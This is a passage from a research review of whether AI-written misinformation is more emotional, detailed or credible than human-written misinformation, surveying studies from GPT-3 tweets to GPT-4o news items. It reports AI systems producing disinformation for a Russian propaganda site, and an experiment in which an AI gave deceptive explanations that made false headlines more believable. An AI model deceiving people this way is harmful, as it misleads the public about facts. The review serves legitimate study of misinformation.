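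Differences in genre also complicate the hand-coded comparison. GPT-3 wrote both a news item and a post for every human document, so half of its 500 texts were of a different type from the document they were based on. A news version of a casual tweet will usually name more people and institutions than the tweet, whether a person or an AI writes it. The word counts avoid this problem if, as the averages imply, they compared news with news and posts with posts.

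Finally, some of the "human misinformation" differs from what people saw online. Of the 6,768 news stories in the original collections, 3,727 came from a dataset collected from the website of Poynter, a journalism institute that runs a network of fact-checkers. One of the typical documents says that people have shared a photo of a man and woman embracing, claiming it shows two Italian doctors who died of COVID-19. This reads like a rumour summarised by a fact-checker, and fact-checkers usually write neutrally. GPT-3's version announces the deaths "with great sadness" and offers condolences to the families. Zhou and colleagues use the pair to illustrate how AI amplifies emotion, but the original Facebook posts may have been just as mournful.

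The researchers had removed fact-checkers' corrections, but a summary like this one contains no correction, so it remained. They don't say how many of the 250 documents are such summaries. The summaries probably don't explain the whole emotional difference, because the Poynter items are classed as news and the difference was larger in posts.

### Emotion in other models and other kinds of text

The version of GPT-3 in the study was the most capable available at the time but is now several generations old. According to Georgia Tech, Zhou later gave the same prompts to ChatGPT and got better answers, some of which corrected the false claims. This may be partly because ChatGPT had more information about COVID-19.

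The closest replication with newer models is Rodrigues and colleagues' comparison of Portuguese news, which used the same LIWC categories. In fake news, ChatGPT used 42% more emotional words than human writers, Mistral 54% more and Llama 67% more. The models also used 54% to 64% fewer informal words. On these two measures, the results are consistent with the pattern in GPT-3's texts.

However, nearly all of the extra emotion was positive. Positive words rose by 70% to 79%, but none of the three models used significantly more negative words than the human authors. ChatGPT's fake news contained 46% fewer words expressing anxiety, whereas GPT-3's COVID-19 texts had contained 59% more.

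Rodrigues and colleagues also compared human and AI versions of true news, and found an even larger difference. Emotional words were 96% to 111% more common in the AI versions. So these models seem to add emotion in general, not just to falsehoods. The difference may be smaller in fake news because people who write fake news already write emotionally.

Two older studies appear to disagree about whether AI text is more emotional than human text. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared ChatGPT with human writers on 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines, and found ChatGPT's texts more emotional and more descriptive in both. The researchers regard an AI hotel review as inherently deceptive because the program has never stayed in a hotel, but such a review makes no false claim about public affairs, so it is very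 different from misinformation about a pandemic.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI-written news was slightly less emotional than human-written news. They collected 13,371 New York Times articles and had six models complete each opening paragraph from the headline and the paragraph's first three words. A program then labelled each paragraph with one emotion or as "neutral". It labelled 52% of the human paragraphs as neutral, compared with 54% to 57% of the AI ones. Fear was the main emotion in 10.8% of the human paragraphs and 8% to 9% of the AI ones. Disgust was also rarer in the AI paragraphs, while joy was slightly more common.

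*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of this research, contrasts the two studies by genre, one being of news and the other of hotel reviews. But genre can't fully explain the difference, because Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in news headlines. The type of model is a more likely reason. ChatGPT has had extra training to follow instructions and give answers people like. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues chose models without that training because they wanted to study what the models had learned from ordinary text. Such models continue whatever text they are given, so after a New York Times headline they produce text similar to the newspaper's.

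The measurements differ too. A paragraph can contain several emotional words and still be neutral overall, so counting emotional words and labelling whole paragraphs can give different results for the same text. This may also explain why the survey reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, even though the LIWC studies find more emotional words in AI text.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models were given the same task, which Zhou and colleagues did not do. Both rewrote a set of truthful and deceptive statements. The models raised the LIWC tone score by an average of 15 points out of 100, while the people lowered it by 1. Whether the original statement was truthful or deceptive made no significant difference to tone. Both groups started from complete statements, so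 the result can't be explained by only the models having to fill in missing context.

The newer studies suggest that instruction-following models tend to write more positively than humans do, and often use more emotional words overall. There is much less evidence that they add fear or anger unless someone asks for it, so the usual summary is broader than these studies support. These findings limit what we can infer about AI text from the psychological experiments. The emotional headlines that Phillips and colleagues wrote for their experiments were all negative, and readers may be less suspicious of a warm or hopeful tone.

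### Emotional requests are a different subject

*Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) examined how the tone of a request affects whether a model produces disinformation. Across 19,800 responses on subjects that included vaccines and climate change, four OpenAI models generally produced disinformation more often when the request was polite and less often when it was rude. The study did not examine the tone of the responses, so it is not evidence about how AI disinformation is worded.

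The researchers checked whether each response contained false or misleading content and whether it came with a warning. They did not measure how emotional the responses were, and a polite request might well produce an unemotional falsehood. The finding matters for how developers build safeguards, but it does not support the claim that AI misinformation is more emotional than human misinformation.

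### Detail in newer models

There is less evidence about detail in newer models than about emotion, and it is mixed. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found slightly more numbers in AI news than in human news, about 2.0% of words compared with 1.8%, and suggested that the models might be supplying specific data to sound convincing. But the same models used slightly fewer proper names. These were also older models writing about real events, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would embellish a falsehood.

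Misinformation from newer models may be less specific than GPT-3's. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared false and neutral paragraphs that two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, wrote on five topics. The false paragraphs often referred to "many residents", "some experts" or "local officials", and placed events "in recent months". Such phrases appeared on average 0.90 to 1.68 times per false paragraph and never in the neutral ones. The study interprets this as a loss of verifiability, because vague references replace specific people, numbers and dates.

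A reader can look up a named specialist at Vanderbilt but not "some experts". Such vague references can make a paragraph seem sourced while giving a fact-checker nothing to test. They barely count as detail if detail means names, places and figures, although a coder comparing them with an unattributed claim might still see them as an addition.

The comparison was between the models' false texts and their own neutral texts, with no human texts, so it doesn't show that newer models are vaguer than people. Human rumours often cite unnamed doctors and officials too. To find out which is more detailed, someone would have to repeat the GPT-3 study with a current model, give human writers the same prompts, and count names, figures and vague references separately in both groups. None of the comparisons described here does all of this.

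Even a careful repeat would describe only how a model writes by default. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared 11,000 human tweets with the same number from each of several models, including GPT-4o. It also tested versions that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to write more like real users. Fine-tuning reduced almost all of the linguistic differences between AI and human tweets. Some of the remaining differences don't fit the idea that AI text is formal, since all four models used more contractions and first-person pronouns than people did. Anyone who fine-tunes a model, or just asks it for a different style, can make its misinformation more or less emotional than the average in any of these studies.

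## Experiments comparing readers' judgments of AI and human texts

Experiments comparing AI and human texts have produced conflicting results. In one, people believed false tweets by GPT-3 slightly more often than false tweets by humans. In another, people believed false statements by GPT-4 much less often than false statements by humans. Most of the other experiments found little difference, including the largest, which covered 27 European countries.

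### A small advantage for false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested how people judged tweets on 11 subjects, including climate change, vaccine safety and the flat Earth. GPT-3 wrote true and false tweets on each subject, and the researchers found existing ones through Twitter's search. Of the 220 tweets used, half came from GPT-3 and half from Twitter, and half were false. The researchers recruited 697 people through Facebook advertisements. Each person read one tweet per subject and judged whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

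Participants correctly identified 92% of the false tweets written by people and 89% of those written by GPT-3. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0032), but Spitale and colleagues call the effect small.

The scores for true tweets change the picture:

| Author of the tweets | True tweets accepted | False tweets accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
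| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 73 points |

GPT-3's advantage was 12 points for true tweets and 3 for false ones. The last column, a simple measure of discernment, shows that people were better at telling true from false when GPT-3 had written the tweets. They found AI misinformation more credible, but this was the smaller part of a general tendency to accept GPT-3's tweets more readily.

Readers also judged GPT-3's tweets faster than tweets written by people. They took about 20 seconds to judge a false tweet by GPT-3 and 23 seconds to judge one by a person. For true tweets, the times were 21 and 29 seconds. The tweets were of similar length, so Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text may be easier to read and understand. That would fit the fluency explanation.

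The article's main results combine all 11 subjects, and a supplementary figure gives the scores for each one, including climate. But the experiment is too small to show whether the overall difference holds for climate alone. There were five climate tweets of each kind, and about 174 people judged each kind. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, as large as the overall difference.

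Some older evidence suggests that AI falsehoods can be more credible than human ones. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* mentions a study by Zellers and colleagues in which an AI model wrote articles to fit a given headline. Readers found these articles more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans.

### Little difference between news articles

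*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports the largest comparison. In May and June 2025, 27,227 people in 27 European countries read short news items about the war in Ukraine. Each person saw four items from human sources and four from GPT-4o, with two true and two false items in each set. Nobody saw both versions of the same story, and the researchers mentioned AI only at the end. The true human-written items came from news outlets. The researchers took the false human-written items from known sources of misinformation or invented them, based on common false stories about the war.

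Stefkovics and Gere produced the AI versions by giving GPT-4o a headline and asking for a picture and a short item that "elaborates on the title and gives more detail". If detail makes falsehoods much more believable, these versions should have had a clear advantage.

Participants rated AI-generated items as seeming only slightly more real than human-written ones on a scale from 1 to 4. In countries that border neither Russia nor Ukraine, false items averaged 2.19 in the AI version and 2.14 in the human version. In the bordering countries, the averages were 2.13 and 2.08. The difference was 0.05 points in both groups, whereas true items scored 0.45 points higher than false ones overall. True AI items had a similarly small advantage over true human ones, and participants were about equally willing to share AI and human items.

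This is the best evidence that AI and human falsehoods are about equally credible, and the differences between them were small in all 27 countries. However, the experiment had many participants but only 24 news items, all about one war, and Stefkovics and Gere acknowledge that their choice of headlines may explain why they found no larger difference.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, tested real propaganda from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and RT, until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change partly because the model's notes were sometimes left in the published articles. One article included a note that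 it took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. Reading an article from either period also made people more likely to agree with its main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

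Wack and colleagues found no significant difference in the website's credibility, but this doesn't prove that credibility was equal. They report a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.05. On the same scale, the AI advantage that Stefkovics and Gere found would be about 0.017, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed it. Even if credibility was equal, AI may have increased the propagandists' output, since DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting it as in its busier period before the change.

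Two other experiments found that readers judged AI and human texts about equally credible, but the human texts were not misinformation. In the first experiment in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, groups of 125 people read either a New York Times story about North Korea or one of three stories that GPT-2 had written from the opening of the Times story. Two of the researchers explained in Al Majalla that they chose the newspaper for its "staid and trustworthy style". Most people in all four groups found their story credible. A second experiment found that readers' partisanship affected how credible they found a story.

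In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, 606 people each read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were introductions from Wikipedia and two were by ChatGPT. The median competence rating was 4.33 out of 5 for both sources. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.33 for ChatGPT and 4.17 for Wikipedia, which was not a significant difference. Making the page look like ChatGPT's website or like Wikipedia didn't affect the ratings. The researchers found no major mistakes when they checked ChatGPT's texts, so the experiment shows that people trust accurate AI text about as much as Wikipedia, but doesn't test whether they would trust a falsehood.

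### Lower ratings for AI falsehoods

*Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* provides the clearest evidence that readers find human falsehoods more believable than AI ones. In this experiment, 988 Americans rated 20 false statements about COVID-19, half of them written by GPT-4. They judged 36.3% of GPT-4's statements to be accurate, compared with 49.6% of the human ones. This gap of about 13 percentage points is over four times the gap for false tweets and in the opposite direction. Participants were about equally willing to share both kinds (11.9% for AI and 11.6% for human).

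However, the human statements had an advantage. They came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. Fact-checkers usually examine claims that are already spreading, so many of these statements had already convinced some people. Some participants had probably seen them before, which may have raised the ratings. GPT-4's statements also included a few familiar rumours, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility.

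The researchers told GPT-4 to "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks", without asking for a convincing one. One of its statements was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or low humidity. In the published examples, the human statements are more specific. One names the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and another says that the second booster contains eight strains of HIV. The experiment shows that a plain AI falsehood can be less credible than a human one, but GPT-4's statements added too little detail for the result to be evidence that detail doesn't make falsehoods more credible.

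Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, also found lower ratings for AI claims, but their readers were simulated. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, each 7 to 25 words long, about 20 events. A language model then rated the claims while playing 2,058 different Americans, using profiles based on real people's survey answers. It also rated 778 fact-checked claims about the same events.

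The fact-checked claims averaged 3.13 for believability on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's claims averaged 2.68 when it had no guidance on persuasion. The average rose to 2.94 when the model was told which persuasion strategies are common in misinformation and which tend to occur together.

"Fact-checked" here means that a fact-checker had examined the claim, not that it was true. In the main collection that Guo and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers rated 76.3% of claims false or misleading and 4.3% true, and gave the remaining 19.4% ratings such as "half true" or "missing context". If the 778 claims have a similar mix, almost a quarter are not plainly false, which would make the human texts look more believable.

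In a separate test, simulated readers gave true claims an average of 4.03. If true claims scored the same here, and unclear ones scored halfway between true and false, a rough calculation puts the average for false claims at about 2.98. GPT-4o's best claims, at 2.94, would be almost as believable, but those it wrote without guidance would still be well below, at 2.68.

Climate change was one of the 20 events, but the averages combine all of them. All 5.7 million reader ratings came from a language model playing different people, so we can infer little from their number about how real people would respond.

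In July 2026, Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 749 American adults to test a way of protecting people from misinformation. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, so the experiment cannot show whether people find AI falsehoods more credible than human ones. Some participants first read a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority and to fear, and practised spotting them. The full version also included a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses such a strategy. Other participants read a shorter text or nothing. Everyone then rated 7 true and 13 false claims from 1 to 7.

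The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. For claims on unfamiliar topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09. The briefing may therefore help people doubt AI falsehoods about unfamiliar subjects without making them doubt true claims, but the benefit is small and uncertain. The researchers did not test the briefing on climate change, because they used only events that were new to the model that simulated the readers.

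### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is certain. The table shows some of the main differences.

| Study | AI model | Readers | Human text | Credibility of the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | 697 Facebook users | Ordinary tweets | Slightly higher |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | 27,227 Europeans | Short news items | Very slightly higher |
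| Wack and colleagues | GPT-3 | 880 Americans | Articles copied by a propaganda site | About equal |
| *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate* | GPT-2 | 125 people per group | New York Times story | About equal |
| *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* | ChatGPT | 606 English speakers | Wikipedia introductions | About equal |
| *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* | GPT-4 | 988 Americans | False claims, mostly from fact-checking sites and earlier research | Lower |
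| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2,058 simulated Americans | Claims examined by fact-checkers | Lower |

The quality of the human text probably explains much of the difference between these results. AI text had its clearest advantage over ordinary tweets, did about as well as professional articles, and did worst against claims that had already attracted fact-checkers' attention. *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* similarly suggests that its results differ from the tweet experiment's because ordinary users' tweets may contain grammatical mistakes that make readers suspicious, whereas news usually doesn't, whether a person or an AI writes it. If so, AI misinformation may have seemed more credible than human misinformation mainly because it was better written than the average tweet.

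The length and purpose of the AI text matter too. GPT-4 wrote one-sentence falsehoods about COVID-19, while GPT-4o could expand a headline into a short news item with a picture. A single sentence has little room for a named expert or an explanation of how something happened. Experiments with short claims may therefore underestimate the credibility of AI articles, and experiments with articles may overestimate that of single AI-written sentences.

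Human selection affects both the AI and the human texts being compared. When Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for false tweets, it produced them in only 80 of 102 attempts. They left out the failures and used only tweets that two researchers had independently classified in the same way. This selection makes GPT-3 look better than its unedited output would, although they chose tweets for being clearly true or false, not for being convincing. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, kept some GPT-3 texts that cast doubt on the claim they were supposed to promote.

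A propagandist could be much choosier. If the believability of a model's texts follows a bell curve, the most believable of twenty will be, on average, nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. None of these experiments measured how credible AI misinformation would be after such selection. DC Weekly is the closest to real use, but its operators published the model's notes, so they can't have checked their articles very carefully.

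Differences in how advanced the models were don't explain the pattern. GPT-3 had a small advantage over human tweets, while the newer GPT-4 did worse than human claims. Model size also made little difference within a single experiment. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports average credibility scores of 6.65, 6.72 and 6.93 for three sizes of GPT-2, although the largest was about four times the size of the smallest. The same paper tested how human the output of 13 models seemed to readers and found that most models released since 2022 could pass as human more than half the time, but this test didn't measure credibility. The newest model in any of the credibility experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024, so they don't show whether later models are more convincing.

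The choice of scale can make a percentage difference look larger or smaller. The often-quoted figure that GPT-4's fake news seemed 19.67% less accurate comes from ratings between 0 and 4. If human statements averaged 2 on that scale, the AI ones would average about 1.6. Numbering the same five answers from 1 to 5 would change these averages to 3 and 2.6, a drop of only about 13%. The share of statements that people believed is easier to compare between studies.

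Even those shares depend on the setting. Spitale and colleagues' participants believed only about one false tweet in ten, while the Europeans rated 34% of false news items as mostly or completely real. The tweets may have been more obviously false, but the participants also knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation and would receive a score. People scrolling through social media are probably less careful. When nearly everyone spots the falsehoods, belief rates for AI and human falsehoods also can't differ much.

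Believing that AI wrote a text could also affect how readers judge it. Stefkovics and Gere cite two studies in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. Their own participants saw no labels. The results might be worse for AI where readers can recognise its writing or expect to come across it.

Simulated readers are not a reliable substitute for real ones. Guo and colleagues gave similar briefings to simulated and real readers, who then rated claims from the same set. With the full briefing, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 1.29 points in the main simulation but only 0.23 points among people. Without any briefing, the gap was 0.77 points for simulated readers, 1.80 for real readers who leaned Republican and 2.44 for those who leaned Democratic. A simulation this inaccurate about how well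 people distinguish true claims from false ones could also be wrong about whether human or AI falsehoods are more believable.

### Why these experiments can't isolate emotion or detail

All these experiments compare whole texts, so emotion and detail vary along with everything else. In the tweet experiment, the AI and human tweets on a subject could make different claims. The articles from DC Weekly came from different sources before and after it adopted AI. Stefkovics and Gere kept the underlying story the same, but their AI versions had new wording, more text and a new picture.

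Even if these effects simply add up, there is one measurement for several unknowns:

difference in credibility = effect of emotion + effect of detail + effect of fluency + effect of everything else

The AI advantage of 0.05 points in the 27-country experiment could mean that none of these features matters much. It could also mean that detail raised the ratings by 0.15 points and emotional wording lowered them by 0.10, with no other effects. Both explanations predict the same advantage, so surveying more people would measure it more precisely but would not show how much each feature contributed.

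Combining these ratings with the word counts from Zhou and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because none of these readers rated the texts that Zhou and colleagues analyzed. The tweets in the Spitale experiment also came from a GPT-3 model, but with different prompts, so they may not have had the same emotion and detail. Even if they did, fluency could still be a cause, given the faster reading times.

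The simulated test by Guo and colleagues comes closest to varying style alone. The same model wrote about the same events with different instructions, and the average rating rose from 2.68 to 2.94 as the guidance on persuasion became more complete. But the guidance covered appeals to authority, fear and group loyalty as well as conspiracy theories and manipulated information, so emotion was only part of it. The model also invented new claims each time instead of rewording the old ones. Guo and colleagues say they did not isolate the effect of any one strategy on belief.

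## Experiments that vary or measure emotion and detail separately

Several experiments have varied the kind of emotion or the amount of detail in AI text, rather than only comparing whole texts, but none has fully tested both in the same falsehoods. Together they provide some evidence that detail makes text more believable and persuasive, but very little evidence that emotion does.

### The four-version design

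Suppose researchers want to test the false claim that a solar farm has contaminated a village's wells. They could write it in four versions:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Little emotion** | The solar farm has contaminated the village's wells. | The solar farm has contaminated the village's wells with cadmium, according to tests on 14 May by Dr Helen Marsh of the county laboratory. |
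| **Much emotion** | It is heartbreaking: the solar farm has contaminated the village's wells. | It is heartbreaking: the solar farm has contaminated the village's wells with cadmium, according to tests on 14 May by Dr Helen Marsh of the county laboratory. |

Each reader sees one version and rates its credibility. The effects are then differences between averages:

effect of emotion = average rating of the two emotional versions − average rating of the two unemotional versions

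effect of detail = average rating of the two detailed versions − average rating of the two bare versions

In a hypothetical experiment with credibility rated from 1 to 7, the unemotional versions score 3.0 without detail and 3.4 with it, and the emotional versions score 2.8 and 3.2. Detail raises credibility by 0.4 points and emotion lowers it by 0.2. If the emotional, detailed version scored only 2.6, detail would raise the credibility of the unemotional text but lower that of the emotional one. An experiment that varied detail only in unemotional texts would not detect this difference.

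The detailed versions in the table are longer, so the researchers would have to pad the others with harmless background, such as how solar panels work. Otherwise readers might be responding to length rather than detail. It is also hard to add emotion without changing the claim. For example, "poisoned" is more emotional than "contaminated", but it is also a more serious accusation. Readers should therefore rate how emotional and how detailed each version seems, to check that the rewriting had the intended effect.

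People and a language model would each write all four versions of many claims. If the model's text were still more credible than a human text with the same emotion and detail, the cause would have to be something else, such as fluency.

An experiment in which each person reads one text needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The same people can be used to test the effects of both emotion and detail. Testing whether the effect of detail depends on emotion takes about four times as many people, if the effect of detail differs by 0.1 standard deviations between more and less emotional texts.

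Even a clear effect of detail would not explain why AI misinformation is more credible than human misinformation. That also depends on how much more detail the AI texts contain:

credibility gap due to detail = extra detail in AI texts × effect of that detail on credibility

If AI texts are no more detailed than human ones, or if readers ignore detail, then detail contributes nothing to any difference in credibility between them. The same reasoning applies to emotion.

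Xue, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a similar design for false health posts in *Mitigating the influence of message features on health misinformation sharing intention*. They varied whether a post's emotional appeal was positive or negative and whether its made-up source was ordinary or authoritative. They also showed some people a label that prompted them to think about accuracy. But they did not compare emotional posts with unemotional ones, and the outcome they measured was willingness to share.

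### Why correlations are weaker evidence

It takes much less work to count the emotional words or figures in existing texts and check whether the texts with more of them get higher ratings. But a text with more figures may also be longer, better organised or about a different subject, and any of these could explain its ratings.

Feature counts can predict the opposite of what readers prefer. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025), AI-written fact-checking articles about health used fewer persuasive strategies and expressed less certainty than articles by human experts. But when 99 people compared the articles without knowing that AI was involved, more than 60% of their responses favoured the AI versions for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness.

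### A partial test with false news

The experiment in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* comes closest to the four-version design. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each read three short news items based on false stories. The stories were that electric cars emit harmful electromagnetic radiation, that the British government was changing its citizen registry because the Cambridge Dictionary had redefined "man" and "woman", and that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. Human authors and ChatGPT each wrote eight versions of every item.

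The neutral versions read like a news agency report, with no adjectives or appeals to emotion. The emotional versions either supported the false story or rejected it. On the electric car story, readers trusted emotional articles supporting the false claim less than neutral ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, human authors' articles scored 4.11 for trust when neutral and 3.55 when emotional. The gap was small for ChatGPT's articles, which scored 4.15 and 3.95. On the dictionary story, however, readers trusted emotional, supportive articles at least as much as neutral ones.

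The difference cannot be attributed to emotion alone. A neutral headline reported that the EU was investigating whether electric cars emit harmful radiation, while a supportive one stated that they do. The neutral headline is easier to believe because it claims less. Two of the three supportive versions also contained a clickbait headline or a toxic phrase attacking a group of people, and both features reduced trust.

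Clickbait reduced trust by 0.46 points. Toxic phrases reduced trust in human-written articles by 0.30 points but had almost no effect on trust in ChatGPT's, perhaps because ChatGPT's insults were milder. In the same analysis, trust was 0.35 points higher for ChatGPT's articles than for human-written ones, although the experiment's overall conclusion was that authorship made no significant difference.

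The test of detail was cleaner. Neutral articles that included data or quotations from experts scored 0.26 points higher than neutral articles without them. The result only just reached statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.5 points. The effect did not clearly differ between human and AI articles. Because only neutral articles came both with and without quotations, the experiment can't show whether quoting an expert would also make an emotional falsehood more credible.

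### Which emotion, or how much?

In *Inspiring climate action*, Thurgood, Balietti and colleagues compared four emotion frames in articles about climate change: hope, threat, sadness and anger. They took human-written stories from the podcast Climate Connections and had GPT-4 write versions with the same titles and length.

*Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* reports results from 1,746 people in the United States. GPT-4's articles were at least as persuasive as human-written ones. The study found no evidence that an article's emotion frame affected how persuasive it was or how GPT-4 compared with human writers.

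This is the most direct test of emotion in AI-written climate articles, but it compared different emotions rather than different amounts of emotion. None of the four frames was unemotional, so the test doesn't show whether emotional writing is more or less persuasive than neutral writing.

The articles were not misinformation either. They encouraged people to act on climate change, so readers had no falsehood to spot. Emotional wording that would make people suspicious of a strange post might seem natural in a story about a real flood. The study also measured persuasion, not credibility.

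The experiment could also have missed small differences between frames. If each person read one article and the groups were the same size, about 440 people read each frame. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

Articles that readers rated as more convincing and more novel were also more persuasive. Novelty may be related to detail, because unfamiliar facts can make an article seem new. The link with convincingness is less informative, because someone whose mind has just changed will naturally call the article convincing, so the rating may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

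GPT-4 also used significantly more words related to psychological drives, such as achievement and power, than human writers did. These words did not significantly predict climate action, so this difference also does not explain how readers responded.

Xie and Li's study of AI-generated health news, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit because it also compared kinds of emotion. Whether the emotion was positive or negative affected people's ability to identify misinformation, as did the source of the information and the channel it came through.

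*When the news comes from a bot* (Zhao, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 1,600 people. Participants read factual, conspiratorial or partisan news items labelled as the work of AI or of a human. They rated items with an AI label lower, whether or not the content was accurate. The label had less effect on ratings of conspiratorial and partisan items, which also made people more willing to engage and share.

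Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional content can override readers' doubts about AI. But a conspiracy story differs from a factual report in its claims as well as its emotion. A reader might share it because the claim is surprising, even if the wording were flat. The experiments therefore suggest that emotional stories can spread despite an AI label, but they don't show that emotion makes the stories credible.

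In a set of studies on texts that debunk health myths, readers rated AI versions higher than human ones on emotional appeal and logical argument, but lower on credibility. All three qualities helped explain how persuasive the texts were, so emotional appeal may make a text more persuasive without making it more credible. Because these texts corrected myths, the findings may not apply to how people read falsehoods.

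No experiment has yet varied the intensity of emotion in AI-written falsehoods. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues noted in an April 2026 talk about their research on AI-edited news that relatively little is known about how changes in sentiment or framing affect credibility. Phillips and colleagues varied the intensity of emotion in false headlines that were not AI-written, and found that more intense emotion lowered belief.

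### Adding reasons to a false verdict

The evidence about detail is better, because several research teams have added information to AI messages and measured the effect. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 Americans. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia.

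Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Half of the feedback was deceptive, labeling false statements true or true ones false.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour, named a campaign and included Raleigh as a stop. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-3 adding the same kinds of detail to COVID-19 falsehoods.

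An AI's deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. This is strong evidence that giving reasons makes an AI's false verdict more convincing, because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not and the verdicts were the same. The comparison can't show whether the effect came from the details in the explanation, its extra length, or the mere impression that the AI had reasons.

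People also believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true without the verdict following from it. For example, a company's support for a politician does not show that the company plans to expand. Belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, which is about as much as explanations raised belief on average. This suggests that detail does not work only by making a text look thorough, because then it would not matter whether the details supported the conclusion. However, the valid and invalid explanations were for different headlines or contained different facts, so this part of the result is less certain.

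Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This comparison gave the paper its title, but deceptive explanations often had more room to move the ratings. Someone who rates a false headline 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 can lower that rating by only half a point after an honest explanation, but can raise it by 3.5 points after a deceptive one. The difference might therefore reflect people's starting points rather than deceptive explanations being more persuasive.

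Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations might have done better because of novelty and emotions such as fear, disgust and surprise. But they found no significant difference between the honest and deceptive explanations in sentiment, length, reading level or subjectivity. Although overall sentiment can hide differences between particular emotions, the experiment provides no positive evidence that emotion accounts for the result.

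The explanations were also better than GPT-3's ordinary output, because the researchers generated several for each of 40 headlines, ranked them with a program, checked the best by hand and kept only 28 headlines. And people on social media would rarely see these claims as feedback from a system that seems to be checking facts for them.

### More facts, sources and statistics

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail more precisely. Its low-detail messages contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and its high-detail messages contained at least two of each. The study also varied how sure the AI sounded. Some messages contained phrases like "I'm not sure", some contained words like "undoubtedly", and the rest were neutral.

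The 304 American participants each saw every combination. They rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI message about it and then rated it again. Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions from an online debating forum.

Detailed messages moved people's answers 3.72 points further towards the AI's position and multiplied the odds that someone would switch sides by about 2.4. Strictly, these estimates apply to messages in which the AI sounded unsure, the baseline in the statistical model, but Wu and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect of detail depended on the AI's confidence. People who initially did not feel strongly about the claim were the easiest to move.

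This experiment fits the report's definition of detail best because it counted sources, facts and figures. But the AI always gave the correct answer to factual questions, so people who trusted the detailed messages were right to do so. The results do not show that made-up sources would have the same effect, although readers who don't check a source have little way of telling whether it is real.

Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues did not match the messages for length, so the detailed ones were longer. The participants also knew that an AI had written the messages, and 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI. A sceptical audience might react differently to statistics from an AI.

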